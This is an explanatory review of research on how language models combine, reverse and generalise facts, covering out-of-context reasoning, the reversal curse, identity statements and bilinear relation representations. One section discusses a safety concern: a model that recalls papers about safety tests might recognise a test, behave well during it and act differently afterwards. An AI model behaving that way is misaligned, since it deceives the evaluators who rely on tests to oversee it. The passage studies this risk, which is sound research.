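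Combining facts can be hard even when they are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt gives the birth years of three people and names three others who share those years, and the model must say when one of the others was born. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text. Detkov and colleagues found a weakness in much stronger models too. When the prompt described a random network of 50–60 points, the same three models could almost always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but they could name a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. A random guess would be right about one time in seven.

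### Stating a fact and implying it

The way a text presents a fact may affect how well a model can use it later. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented 20 countries, gave each a capital, and made each capital famous for an animal. They wrote two kinds of training text about these facts.

The narrative text states a fact outright in ten different wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The other kind, called referencing text, only implies the fact. With real names, a referencing passage might state that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and then that the capital of France is coloured green, which implies that Paris is the capital of France. All three cities appear in the passage, so co-occurrence ties Paris no more closely to France than it does London or Rome.

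To find out what the models had learned from each kind of text, the researchers used two ratios. For a country $h$, a relation $r$ and the right city $t$, they are

$$\text{comparison ratio} = \frac{p(t \mid r, h)}{p(t' \mid r, h)}, \qquad \text{negation ratio} = \frac{p(t \mid r, h)}{p(t \mid \neg r, h)},$$

where $t'$ is another city and $\neg r$ is the negated relation. A model that knows the fact should have a high score on both. It should expect "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" more than it expects other cities there, and also more than it expects "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is not". If it has merely learned which words go together, the "not" will make little difference and the negation ratio will be close to 1.

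After training on narrative text, Llama 3 and Gemma models had a high comparison ratio and a negation ratio close to 1. After training on referencing text, they scored well on both. The two kinds of text also led to very different results on questions:

| Question | Llama 3 8B, narrative | Llama 3 8B, referencing | Gemma 7B, narrative | Gemma 7B, referencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |
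| Reversed: which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% | 49.9% | 92.5% |
| Indirect: which of two cities' animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% | 55.0% | 68.0% |
| Two-hop: which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% | 36.2% | 81.2% |

The direct question doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of learning, since co-occurrence is enough to answer it. The indirect question offers only two cities, so a model could get half of them right by guessing, and Gemma trained on narrative text did little better than that. (The reversal scores for narrative text are surprisingly high compared with those for the invented celebrities. Some of the ten wordings may name the animal first, and the prompts included five worked examples.)

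Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to co-occurrence, which is easier to learn than the fact itself and so interferes with learning it. But the referencing text also gives the model practice at a two-hop task. To predict "green" in the sentence about France, the model has to recall Paris from its weights, without writing it, and then look up the colour of Paris in the passage. The advantage may therefore come from practice in using facts as intermediate steps, which is also what mattered in the eight-layer transformer, and not only from the absence of a shortcut.

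The facts are also stored in different places. When the researchers reset parts of a finetuned model to their original values, they found that the knowledge from narrative text that it used for direct questions was mostly in the middle layers, while the knowledge that supported other questions was in the lowest third. Facts stored in low layers are available early enough for later layers to use them. But location alone does not seem to be enough for the model to combine two facts, since the attempt to place the facts about Russ and Hay in the right order failed.

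### The chatbot that answers in German

In the examples so far, the model had to produce a word or choose a statement. It is more striking when a model combines two trained facts to change its behaviour. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, finetuned GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One, Pangolin, answers in German. Another gives wrong answers on purpose, and a third replies to the name of a country with its international calling code. The training text contained no example replies from these seven chatbots.

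The researchers then asked the model a question in English and prompted it to answer as one of the chatbots. When the prompt named the chatbot, the model had to connect only one description with its own behaviour. It didn't learn to do this when each description was repeated 300 times. After finetuning on 300 different rewordings of each description instead, the largest GPT-3 model performed the right task 17% of the time on average, compared with 2% before finetuning.

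In the two-hop version, the prompt named only the company, as in "Latent's AI assistant". One set of documents linked Latent AI to Pangolin, and another linked Pangolin to German. No document about Latent AI mentioned the task. The best model, LLaMA-13B, performed the right task 9% of the time on average. GPT-3 models did much better on the German task, and with one version of the prompt they gave most of their answers in German.

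Berglund and colleagues call this out-of-context reasoning because the prompt contains neither "Pangolin" nor any mention of German, so they conclude that the model must be using facts from its training documents to answer in German. They require the connection between the document and the prompt to be too subtle to understand just by matching words. The model also has to turn a description into an action without writing down any intermediate steps.

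In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues suggest another explanation. Associative cues may be enough to produce the answer, even if that takes several steps. "Latent" appears near "Pangolin" in training and "Pangolin" appears near "German", so a prompt about Latent might make "German" more likely through those two links. A further association, from the word "German" to German words, would produce the behaviour. They add that their own models showed some multi-step association on syllogisms in the knowledge base, and that scores in studies like this one are usually low.

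Berglund and colleagues define out-of-context reasoning by whether a training document influences the answer and by how hard the connection is to grasp. Their definition doesn't require the model to use logic, so an answer that came from association could still qualify. The dispute is only about whether the model used the meaning of "makes" and "answers in".

A control experiment in the same paper rewarded two LLaMA-7B models for positive film reviews and gave a much larger reward for writing in German. The model trained on descriptions of Pangolin found the German reward and used German 88% of the time, while the model trained without them never found it. This shows that the descriptions caused the behaviour, but not whether they did so through logical inference or association.

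German is about the easiest of the seven tasks to reach by association, because the idea of German evokes German vocabulary. The word "incorrectly" doesn't evoke any particular wrong answer, and "calling code" doesn't evoke the code for Zimbabwe. If the model relied only on association, its two-hop score should therefore come almost entirely from German. A model that answered in German 63% of the time and failed the other six tasks would average 9%. LLaMA-13B also averaged 9% but may have reached it differently, so an average over tasks can't show whether the model relied on association.

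An experiment could distinguish inference from association by keeping the associations equal and varying only the meaning. Suppose the training text mentions Latent AI equally often with two chatbots. Latent makes Pangolin, which answers in German, and has sued the maker of Heron, which answers in French. When asked to answer as Latent's assistant, a model that uses these relations should choose German, while one that relies on association should choose French about as often as German. Negation would give a sharper contrast. If hundreds of documents state that Pangolin never answers in German, association should make German answers more likely, while understanding should make them less likely. The negation ratios after narrative training give reason to expect that some finetuned models would fail.

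### What models do with texts about themselves

Berglund and colleagues chose chatbots because they were concerned about safety testing. Training data includes papers that describe how researchers test models. A model that recognised such a test and recalled the relevant paper might behave well during the test and differently afterwards, even if the prompt didn't mention the paper. They expected this ability to improve with scale, as it did across the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 sizes they tested.

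Whether a model infers or associates affects which training texts should cause concern. If it infers, a paper that describes a test may influence it even if the paper shares no vocabulary with the test, and searching the training data for suspicious words won't find every such paper. If it associates, the influence should depend on how often words occur together and be strongest when the prompt resembles the text. The Pangolin experiment needed hundreds of rewordings, which fits association, though a model that infers might also need them to store the facts properly.

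The low scores of 2023 offer little reassurance about current models. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on two-hop questions shows that a model can now combine well-known facts without writing out intermediate steps, and a much-discussed safety test could become one of those facts. But changing its behaviour because of a recalled description is very different from answering a trivia question, where the prompt states which two facts to combine.

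Relying on association would also carry a risk, because negation has little effect on which words a model associates. For example, a developer might add thousands of training documents stating that its assistant never deceives the people who test it. If the model learned only which words go together, it would associate the assistant more strongly with deceiving testers, rather than learn how it is supposed to behave.

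## How gradient descent can build a reverse link from other statements

The associative route works only if training on a set of statements can create a link that none of them contains. Researchers can calculate exactly when this happens in a very small transformer trained by gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a model's weights. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" alone creates no link from Bob to Alice, but adding uninformative statements such as "the name of Alice is Alice" can create one.

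### Why a forward fact leaves the reverse link alone

Suppose a model stores its knowledge in a table of scores. The entry $W(y, x)$ is the score of the answer $y$ when the input is $x$, and a higher score means a higher probability $p(y \mid x)$. One training step on "Alice → Bob" changes the table by

$$\Delta W(y, \text{Alice}) = \eta \, \bigl( \mathbb{1}[y = \text{Bob}] - p(y \mid \text{Alice}) \bigr),$$

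where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathbb{1}[y = \text{Bob}]$ is 1 for Bob and 0 for everyone else. Bob's score rises and all the others fall, but every change is in Alice's column. The answer to "Who is Bob's wife?" comes from Bob's column, which stays as it was.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, turned this observation into theorems. Their simplest model scores a pair of tokens as $x^\top \Theta y$, where $x$ and $y$ are fixed random vectors for the two tokens and $\Theta$ is the matrix that the model learns. It trains on many pairs in both orders and on one pair in only the forward order. If $L(t)$ is the training loss after time $t$, and $L_{\text{rev}}(t)$ is the loss on the one missing reversal, then with high probability

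$$\frac{L_{\text{rev}}(t)}{L_{\text{rev}}(0)} \ge \left( \frac{L(t)}{L(0)} \right)^{\varepsilon}.$$

The exponent $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily close to zero if the vectors are long enough. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, training that cuts the loss on the trained facts by a factor of 1,000 lowers the loss on the reversal by at most 7%.

Zhu and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer's probability for a trained answer approaches 1, while its probability for an untrained reversal never exceeds $1/M$, where $M$ is the vocabulary size.

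Both models had little chance of learning what an inverse relation is, because the first has no relation words and the second doesn't use them to predict an answer. The proofs therefore explain why the reverse link is missing, but they don't establish whether a model that uses relation words could learn to invert from other pairs trained in both directions. An experiment tested this with a 24-layer GPT-2-style transformer, trained on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. The model did no better than chance on the missing directions of those 60 pairs.

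### Two matrices where one would do

Zhu and colleagues merged two of the transformer's matrices into one to make the proof manageable. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that this seemingly harmless simplification removes a way for one fact to affect another.

Ma and colleagues use the version with separate matrices. The input is a name $s$ and a relation $r$, and each has a vector, or embedding, $z$. The model gives both equal attention and computes

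$$f(s, r) = \tfrac{1}{2} \, W_O W_V^\top (z_s + z_r),$$

which lists a score for every possible answer. The value matrix $W_V$ turns each token into an internal vector, and the output matrix $W_O$ turns internal vectors into scores. Their product $W = W_O W_V^\top$ is the output-value matrix. It does the same job as the table of scores above.

Merging the two matrices doesn't change which tables the model can store, but it changes which one gradient descent finds. Many tables fit the same training facts. Call the right answer's score minus a wrong answer's score the margin, and consider all the tables that give every training fact a margin of at least 1. If the model learns $W$ as a single matrix, gradient descent tends towards the table with the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If it learns two matrices, gradient descent tends towards the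 smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, the strengths $s_\alpha$ of the separate patterns in a singular value decomposition. The reason is the identity

$$\lVert W \rVert_* = \min_{W_O W_V^\top = W} \tfrac{1}{2} \left( \lVert W_O \rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_V \rVert_F^2 \right).$$

Gradient descent favours small entries in the two matrices it adjusts, which amounts to favouring a small nuclear norm in their product.

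Every non-zero entry adds to the Frobenius norm, so an entry that no training fact needs stays at zero. The nuclear norm depends on how many patterns the table needs and how strong they are. If two columns are almost the same, filling in a missing entry can make them identical. One pattern is then enough for both, and the norm falls even though the table has one more non-zero entry.

### What identity statements add

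Ma and colleagues proved two theorems about the table with the smallest nuclear norm, for any number of couples from two upwards:

- If training contains only forward facts ("Alice's husband is Bob"), then on the question "Who is Bob's wife?" the margin between Alice and any other wife is exactly zero.
- If training also contains identity statements, which map each name to itself ("the name of Alice is Alice", "the name of Bob is Bob"), then Alice's margin over everyone else is positive.

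A two-by-two matrix illustrates the difference, though it leaves out part of the full problem. The columns are inputs and the rows are outputs, with one of each for Alice and Bob. Each entry is how much the input favours the output person over others in the same group (other wives or other husbands). The entry for the reverse link, from Bob to Alice, is $x$.

$$\text{forward facts only: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{with identity statements: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

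The first matrix has singular values 1 and $|x|$, so its nuclear norm is $1 + |x|$, which is smallest at $x = 0$. The squared nuclear norm of any two-by-two matrix is the sum of its squared entries plus twice the absolute value of its determinant. The second matrix therefore has nuclear norm $\sqrt{(1-x)^2 + 4}$ when $x \le 1$ and $1 + x$ when $x > 1$.

| Reverse link $x$ | Nuclear norm, forward facts only | Nuclear norm, with identity statements | Frobenius norm, with identity statements |
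|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.06 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.29 |

With identity statements, the nuclear norm is smallest at $x = 1$, where the two columns are the same. The Frobenius norm is still smallest at zero, so a model with a merged matrix would not gain the link. (In the full proof, the nuclear norm of this small matrix appears multiplied by the number of couples minus one. A second term covers the choice between husbands and wives. The theorem guarantees only that the link is positive, not that it equals 1.)

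The same effect is visible in the internal vectors. With two matrices, the score is the product $W(y, x) = o_y \cdot v_x$ of an output vector and an input vector, and a training step that raises it moves the two vectors towards each other. Training on "Alice → Bob" and "Bob → Bob" pulls the input vectors of Alice and Bob towards Bob's output vector, so they become similar. Training on "Alice → Alice" then pulls Alice's output vector towards Alice's input vector. Because Bob's input vector is similar to Alice's, this also raises Alice's score when Bob is the input, which is the reverse link. With forward facts alone, Bob never appears as an input, so no training step makes Bob's input vector more like Alice's.

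### The inverse relation is built in

A link from Bob to Alice is not enough for a correct answer, because the identity statements also link Bob to Bob. The relation word has to raise Alice's score above Bob's. For the input Alice, the model must answer "Alice" when asked for the name and "Bob" when asked for the husband, each with a margin of at least 1. The word "husband" therefore has to shift the scores by at least 2 from wives to husbands. Ma and colleagues assume that the embedding of "wife" is the exact negative of the embedding of "husband", so "wife" shifts the scores by the same amount from Bob to Alice.

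Much of the result depends on this assumption. If "wife" were a new word, its embedding would add nothing to the scores, "Bob, wife" would have the same effect as "Bob, name", and the model would answer "Bob". Ma and colleagues defend the assumption by citing older work on word embeddings, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". They regard opposite directions for inverse relations as an idealisation of what a model learns in pretraining. That is plausible for "husband" and "wife", but it can't hold for symmetric relations. "Friend" is its own inverse, so its embedding would have to equal its own negative and therefore be zero, which is the embedding reserved for identity.

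The model is idealised in other ways too. Each name is a single token whose embedding has nothing in common with any other name's, the attention weights are fixed, and the theorems assume that only one table has the smallest norm. The theory guarantees only that gradient descent's limiting direction satisfies the conditions for a possible minimum, not that gradient descent reaches this table. In an experiment with ten pairs, however, the one-layer model's trained weights matched the predicted table, and the model answered all the reversals correctly.

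### From one layer to a pretrained model

Ma and colleagues then finetuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two tasks, one with husbands and wives and one with parents and children. For each task, they formed 100 random pairs from real first names. Training on forward facts alone gave zero accuracy on reversals, and adding identity statements raised it to about 50% on both tasks.

These were not the identity statements of the theorem, though. With "The name of Alice is? Alice", the model never learned the reversals. It learned to copy instead, and eventually answered "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob" about 60% of the time. The successful training set used a different wording:

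- "The name of Alice's husband is? Bob" (six copies)
- "The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice"
- "The name of Bob is? Bob"

Together with the first statement, the second implies the answer, although it sounds as empty as the original. If Alice's husband is Bob, then "the wife of Alice's husband" and "the wife of Bob" are the same person, so Bob's wife is Alice. This deduction substitutes one description for another and never inverts "husband", so the reversal is no longer strict under Chaudhry and colleagues' definition. The second statement also gives the model practice at producing each tested name after "the wife of". A more demanding test would add such statements for half of the couples and ask about the other half.

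Other results from the same experiment suggest how fragile the effect is:

| Change | Accuracy on reversals |
|---|---|
| Names of one token (numbers such as "34") | nearly 100% |
| Names of two tokens ("Sophia") | about 50% |
| Names of three tokens ("Catalina") | about 10% |
| Weight decay of 0.15 | 12% |
| Weight decay of 0.30 | 55% |
| Weight decay of 0.45 | 33% |

Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at every training step and also favours a small nuclear norm. The rise from 12% to 55% therefore fits the theory, but the theory does not explain the later fall. Even with the successful wording, after a few steps the model answered nearly every question by copying instead of reversing. By step 200 it copied only about 10% of the time, but then it slowly began to copy more again.

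### New residents who speak Japanese

Ma and colleagues also proved that reversal with identity statements is the same problem as one Huang and colleagues had already analysed as a model of out-of-context reasoning. In that problem, the training data include where many people live and which language some of them speak. All the residents of Japan whose language is included speak Japanese. The model is then tested on the language of other residents of Japan, for whom the training data include only where they live.

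| Step | Language | Marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with both facts | A resident of Japan who speaks Japanese | "Alice's husband", whose name is Bob and whose wife is Alice |
| Someone with only the shared fact | A new resident of Japan | Bob, whose name is Bob |
| Prediction | The new resident speaks Japanese | Bob's wife is Alice |

The translation works because the one-layer model only adds embeddings, so the sum of the vectors for "Alice" and "husband" can be treated as the vector of a single subject, "Alice's husband". If the identity relation's embedding is the average of the forward and inverse relations' embeddings, both problems reduce to the same minimisation and have the same solution.

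Huang and colleagues calculated how strong the prediction will be. If training gives the language of $m_{\text{train}}$ residents of each country, and $m_{\text{test}}$ others have only a place, the margin of the right language over any wrong answer is at least

$$\min \left\{ \sqrt{m_{\text{train}} / m_{\text{test}}},\; 1 \right\}.$$

With one known speaker and three new residents, the margin over the other languages is at least 0.58 for the model with separate matrices, but always zero for the model with a merged matrix. An experiment with 20 facts and four people per fact agreed with the theory. When training included both facts for only one person in each group of four, the model with separate matrices made the right predictions for the other three, while the merged model only memorised the training facts.

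The formula contains nothing about *why* the two facts go together. The same training should therefore connect facts that have no causal link. To test this, Huang and colleagues finetuned five language models on 100 invented people. For each kind of fact, they made five pairs, such as "was born in Brazil" with "codes in Assembly", and gave each pair to 20 people. For four of these people, training stated both facts, and for the other 16 only the first. The table shows the average rank of the paired answer among ten candidates, where 0 means that the model considers it the most probable:

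| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

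Five of the ten candidates are of the right kind (languages, for example). A model that had learned only to pick the right kind, and ranked those five at random, would average a rank of 2. Of the 20 results for unrelated facts, 17 are better than that, some only slightly. The ranks look somewhat better than they should because Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and reported the one with the best test result. Even so, Gemma almost always predicted that a new person born in Brazil would use the same programming language as the four in its training data.

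The models had already learned from pretraining that Parisians speak French, so the four examples alone don't explain the near-perfect results for real languages. The same knowledge conflicted with the wrong languages, which may be why Qwen failed to learn them.

The pattern also appeared with real people. Huang and colleagues took 500 names from a question-answering dataset and randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports. The average rank of the paired sport was between 0.68 and 3.30 among 20 candidates, where guessing among the ten sports would give 4.5. (Llama 3 8B's result varied too much between runs to mean anything.)

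Huang and colleagues call the unrelated predictions hallucinations. These predictions are reasonable guesses, because all four people in each group whose programming language was known used the same one, and they count as correct within the invented dataset. But they don't follow logically from anything in the training text, and the models reach them in the same way as the true predictions about language. A correct prediction in this kind of test is therefore no evidence that a model understands the connection between living somewhere and speaking the language used there.

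### Shared properties and the order of learning

Identity statements are rare in ordinary text, but statements about shared properties are everywhere and can have the same effect. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, analysed exactly the kind of case in which feathers make an animal a bird. Their training facts are that pikas have feathers, that finches have feathers and that pikas are birds, and the model has to conclude that finches are birds. (Real pikas are furry mammals, but the theory doesn't depend on that.)

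They proved that in a simplified transformer block, training on all three kinds of fact together makes the model's internal vectors for the two animals point in almost the same direction. Whatever the model learns about pikas then also applies to finches. The proof requires the shared property to appear more often than the category, much as Ma and colleagues needed six copies of each forward fact. Xu and colleagues found that equal numbers can be enough in practice.

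The model succeeds if it learns the shared property before the category, but fails if it first learns that finches have feathers and pikas are birds, and only then that pikas have feathers. In the second order, the two animals have unrelated vectors when the model learns the category, so the category doesn't transfer from one to the other. The proof assumes a frozen layer, which makes this failure more likely because training that layer could bring the vectors together later. But a GPT-2 model with no frozen layers also failed, with a success rate of 0.7%, compared with 100% for the other order.

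With larger pretrained models and ordinary words, the effect was weaker but still clear. Xu and colleagues finetuned three models on facts such as "Chair is used for resting", "Sofa is used for resting" and "Sofa is classified as Furniture", then asked for the category of the chair:

| Order of training | Llama 3 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts together | 73% | 85% | 84% |
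| Category last | 86% | 72% | 75% |
| Shared property last | 53% | 33% | 34% |

The models had surely learned before finetuning that chairs are furniture, so the percentages overstate what they inferred from these facts. That can't explain the differences between the rows, since all three use the same facts. A model that looked up the stored facts when it received the question should do about equally well whatever order it learned them in. The dependence on order suggests that the link forms mostly during training, when the category spreads to whatever resembles the sofa at the time.

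Reversals in a hierarchy could work the same way. If shared properties make the vectors of "birds" and "raptors" similar, training on "raptors include eagles" will also link birds to eagles.

### Is the new link a rule or an association?

Ma and colleagues present identity statements as a way to encourage models to learn higher-level rules. This has some merit, because the reverse link depends on the forward fact. If training leaves out "Alice's husband is Bob", it doesn't make the vectors of Alice and Bob similar, and the link never forms. The reverse link therefore differs from a link between eagles and birds that comes entirely from other facts.

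But the link doesn't depend on the meaning of "husband". If the fact were "Alice admires Bob", the same training would connect Bob to Alice just as strongly, although admiration is often one-sided. The only logical part of the theory is the opposite embeddings of "husband" and "wife", which the researchers set by hand. The theory therefore leaves open whether trained models learn to represent inverse relations in a usable form. If the training text also named Carl as Alice's boss and included identity statements about Carl, a model of this kind would link Carl to Alice too, and would probably answer "Alice" when asked for Carl's wife.

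Evidence from two-hop questions also points towards association. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, were the first to propose identity statements, as a way to help a model combine "Russ is married to Hay" with "Hay was born in Showing". They proved that a one-layer model like that of Ma and colleagues answers the two-hop question correctly only if "Hay → Hay" is added. Similarity again explains the result, because Russ and Hay both predict "Hay", so Hay's birthplace carries over to Russ. The model gains a direct link from Russ to Showing, which Lin and colleagues call a shortcut, without working out who Russ's spouse is.

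Each identity statement seems to help a model answer questions only about the entity it describes. When Lin and colleagues kept the statements for only some bridge entities and hid or corrupted the rest, accuracy closely matched the proportion they had kept. If the statements had taught a general skill, the model should have been able to answer questions about the other entities too.

A direct link is also not enough when one person has several relations. If Russ's spouse was born in Showing and Russ's boss was born elsewhere, Russ becomes linked to both cities, and the model has to use the question to choose the right one. Transformers in the style of GPT-2, LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma, trained from scratch with identity statements, were nearly perfect with one kind of first relation, but their accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations rose to nine. The accuracy of the one-layer model,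 which can only add up associations, declined in much the same way as that of the standard GPT-2.

Lin and colleagues also looked for direct links in larger pretrained models. They finetuned the models on single facts and then used prompts with the first relation missing, such as one that asks in which city a *novel*, rather than its author, was born. When a model could answer the full two-hop question, it also tended to give a high probability to the author's birthplace after this nonsensical prompt. A direct association between the novel and the city would explain this result, but it doesn't rule out a real intermediate step, because a model might interpret the prompt as asking about the author.

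According to Lin and colleagues, pretrained models already have something like identity statements, because they learn to repeat words. This could help explain why models combine real facts better than invented ones. But learning to repeat words can't be enough for reversals, because Llama-3.2-1B can repeat a name from its prompt, yet it reversed none of the couples when trained only on forward facts. The theory depends on the weights linking each particular name to itself, and a model can copy a name from the prompt without such a link.

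Training settings also affect the kind of solution a model finds from the same facts. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-2 much smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay, it handled many relations far better. Its internal state after reading "Russ" and "spouse" also moved closer to its state after reading "Hay", which did not happen in the standard model. A model that represents Russ's spouse as Hay has taken the intermediate step that the shortcut skips.

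## When models learn the rule of a relation

A model can invert "birds include eagles" by rule only if it has learned that "include" and "are a type of" are inverses. The obvious way to learn this is from other facts that the training text states in both directions. Several groups have trained transformers from scratch on thousands of such pairs, then tested them on facts stated in only one direction. Some of these models got nearly every reversal right, and others got almost none.

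### Thousands of made-up families

In the 2026 study of made-up families, Zhu and colleagues varied how many families the model could learn from. Each family has three people and seven facts: an inverse pair ("A is the father of B", "B is the son of A"), a symmetric pair ("B is the friend of C", "C is the friend of B") and three jobs. In most runs, the researchers wrote ten paragraphs about each family, varying the wording and shuffling the sentences. For 500 test families, they left out one sentence of each pair.

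Some test questions were about these 500 families, so the model had to rely on its weights. Others were about new people, and the model had to complete a prompt that supplied the premise, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of".

Completions about new people improved suddenly as the amount of training data grew. For inverse relations, a 12-layer model scored near 0% after training on 2,000 families, 18% after 5,000 and 95% after 10,000. A pretrained GPT-2 small made a similar jump later, from 38% after 30,000 families to 99% after 50,000. A rule that combines two facts (the father of a father is a grandfather) needed still more data. Accuracy was near 0% with 50,000 training samples and 47.6% with 100,000.

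Variety mattered as well as quantity. These are the results with 10,000 families:

| Paragraphs per family | Inverse relations | Symmetric relations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 30.2% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 66.6% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 97.0% |

But variety did not make up for having too few families. With only 2,000 families, the score stayed at zero even when there were 100 paragraphs about each.

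Zhu and colleagues warn that "shallow matching" may be enough to answer some of these prompts. In "A is the father of B. B is the son of", the only other name is A, so a model can answer correctly by copying it, without having learned what "son" means. Training reinforces this copying because each paragraph about a training family contains both sentences of a pair.

Completing such prompts was also a separate skill from answering questions about the test families. A 12-layer model trained on 2,000 families got over 95% of the implied facts about the test families right but almost no completions about new people. Two-layer models trained on more than 10,000 families did the opposite, with up to about 85% on new people and near 0% on the test families. With 200,000 training families, even 12-layer models scored below 5% on the test families. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the number of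 names the model has to memorise, since deeper models did much better. The sudden rise therefore shows that a model has learned to invert a sentence it has just read, but not that it can apply the rule to facts stored in its weights.

The 95% on the test families is limited evidence for that, because the questions keep the trained order of the names. In a test family, each person comes first in at most one statement about another person, so a model could ignore the word "son" and name whoever follows A. Accuracy fell sharply when the questions reversed the order, but it would also fall for a model that knows the rule and can't get from B back to A. These scores therefore don't show whether the model used the rule. Giving A a second relation, for example by making A the boss of somebody else, would help.

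### Families of ten

*Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because its test questions do reverse the names. The study uses 1,000 invented families of ten people. For half of the families, the training text gives all 36 facts about who is whose husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother or sister. For the other half, it leaves out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers. For one of these families, the text might include the fact that Cody's son is Julian, and the test would then ask for Julian's father.

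The researchers trained 27 models of 206 million parameters each, using nine strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. Every model learned the training facts perfectly, but those trained with weight decay below 1 all did badly on the missing facts. With stronger weight decay, some models still did badly, while others were almost always right. Models with the same architecture and training text can therefore succeed or fail, and changing only the random seed can change the outcome.

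All ten people in a family share a surname and three of them are fathers, so a model that guessed among those three would be right a third of the time. A model could do better by picking whichever father shares the most trained statements with the person in question. For Julian, this gives Cody, which is correct. For Julian's sister Jamie, it gives the wrong man, because one statement connects her with her father Cody ("Cody's daughter is Jamie") and two connect her with her husband Jacob. In the example family that Kim and colleagues print, this method gets 8 of the 12 missing facts right, or 67%. The best models were close to 100%, so they must have used more than the number of shared statements.

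The training documents may have helped, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the models that failed were trained on the same ones. Each document contains all the facts about a family, in one of 1,000 random orders, so the models were trained many times to predict "Cody" after text that mentions Julian, which wouldn't happen with isolated facts.

### Relations as matrices

To find out how the successful models differed, Kim and colleagues took the internal vector for each person and looked for a mathematical pattern connecting the vectors of relatives. In a bilinear pattern, each relation $r$ has a matrix $M_r$, and the score

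$$f_r(s, o) = s^\top M_r \, o$$

is 1 if $o$ is the $r$ of $s$ and 0 if not. ("Bilinear" means that the score is linear in each of the two vectors when the other stays the same.) For example, let Emily's vector be $(1, 0)$, let Curtis's be $(0, 1)$, and let

$$M_{\text{husband}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then "Emily's husband is Curtis" scores 1 and "Curtis's husband is Emily" scores 0.

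The researchers fitted the matrices on 125 families and tested them on another 125. In the middle layers of a successful model, the matrices identified the right relative more than 95% of the time. In models that failed the reversals, the matrices did badly in every layer, although those models had memorised the same facts. A simpler pattern, in which each relation adds a fixed vector to the person's vector, worked only for husbands and wives, even in the successful models.

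In a bilinear pattern, transposing a relation's matrix, which swaps its rows and columns, should give the inverse relation, and multiplying two relations' matrices should give a chain such as "the mother's husband". Both predictions held in the successful models but not in the others.

The inversion test adds little, however, because for any matrix at all

$$s^\top M \, o = o^\top M^\top s.$$

Once $M_{\text{husband}}$ gives the right scores for husbands, its transpose automatically gives the same scores for wives. The test for chains is more informative. To get from a child $s$ to the father $o$ through the mother, one has to add up the scores over every person $e$ who might be the mother:

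$$\sum_e \left(s^\top M_{\text{mother}} \, e\right)\left(e^\top M_{\text{husband}} \, o\right) = s^\top M_{\text{mother}} \Big( \sum_e e\,e^\top \Big) M_{\text{husband}} \, o.$$

Multiplying the two matrices directly leaves out the sum in the large brackets. This doesn't matter if people's vectors spread evenly in all directions, because the sum is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Fitting the matrices one at a time doesn't guarantee an even spread, so the model's vectors could have failed the test.

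### Reading a name and producing it

A bilinear pattern can make reversals automatic, but only if the model represents a person the same way when reading their name as when producing it. The forward question then has the score $s^\top M_r \, o$ and the reverse question $o^\top M_{r'} \, s$, where $r'$ is the inverse relation. If the model has learned from other pairs that $M_{r'}$ is the transpose of $M_r$, the two scores are always equal, so learning a new forward fact raises both.

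Suppose instead that the model uses a vector $a_x$ when it reads the name of $x$ and a different vector $b_x$ when it produces that name. The scores become

$$\text{forward: } a_s^\top M_r \, b_o, \qquad \text{reverse: } a_o^\top M_{r'} \, b_s.$$

They now share no vectors. The model can learn the forward fact by adjusting $a_s$ and $b_o$, which does not change the reverse score, however well the model has learned the inverse relation.

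Wang and Sun (2025) suggest in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that something like this happens in real transformers. In neuroscience and psychology, the binding problem is the question of how a brain or network joins information from different places into a single concept. A transformer represents a name in its lower layers when reading it and in its upper layers when about to produce it. Wang and Sun conjecture that the transformer fails to treat these two representations as the same person.

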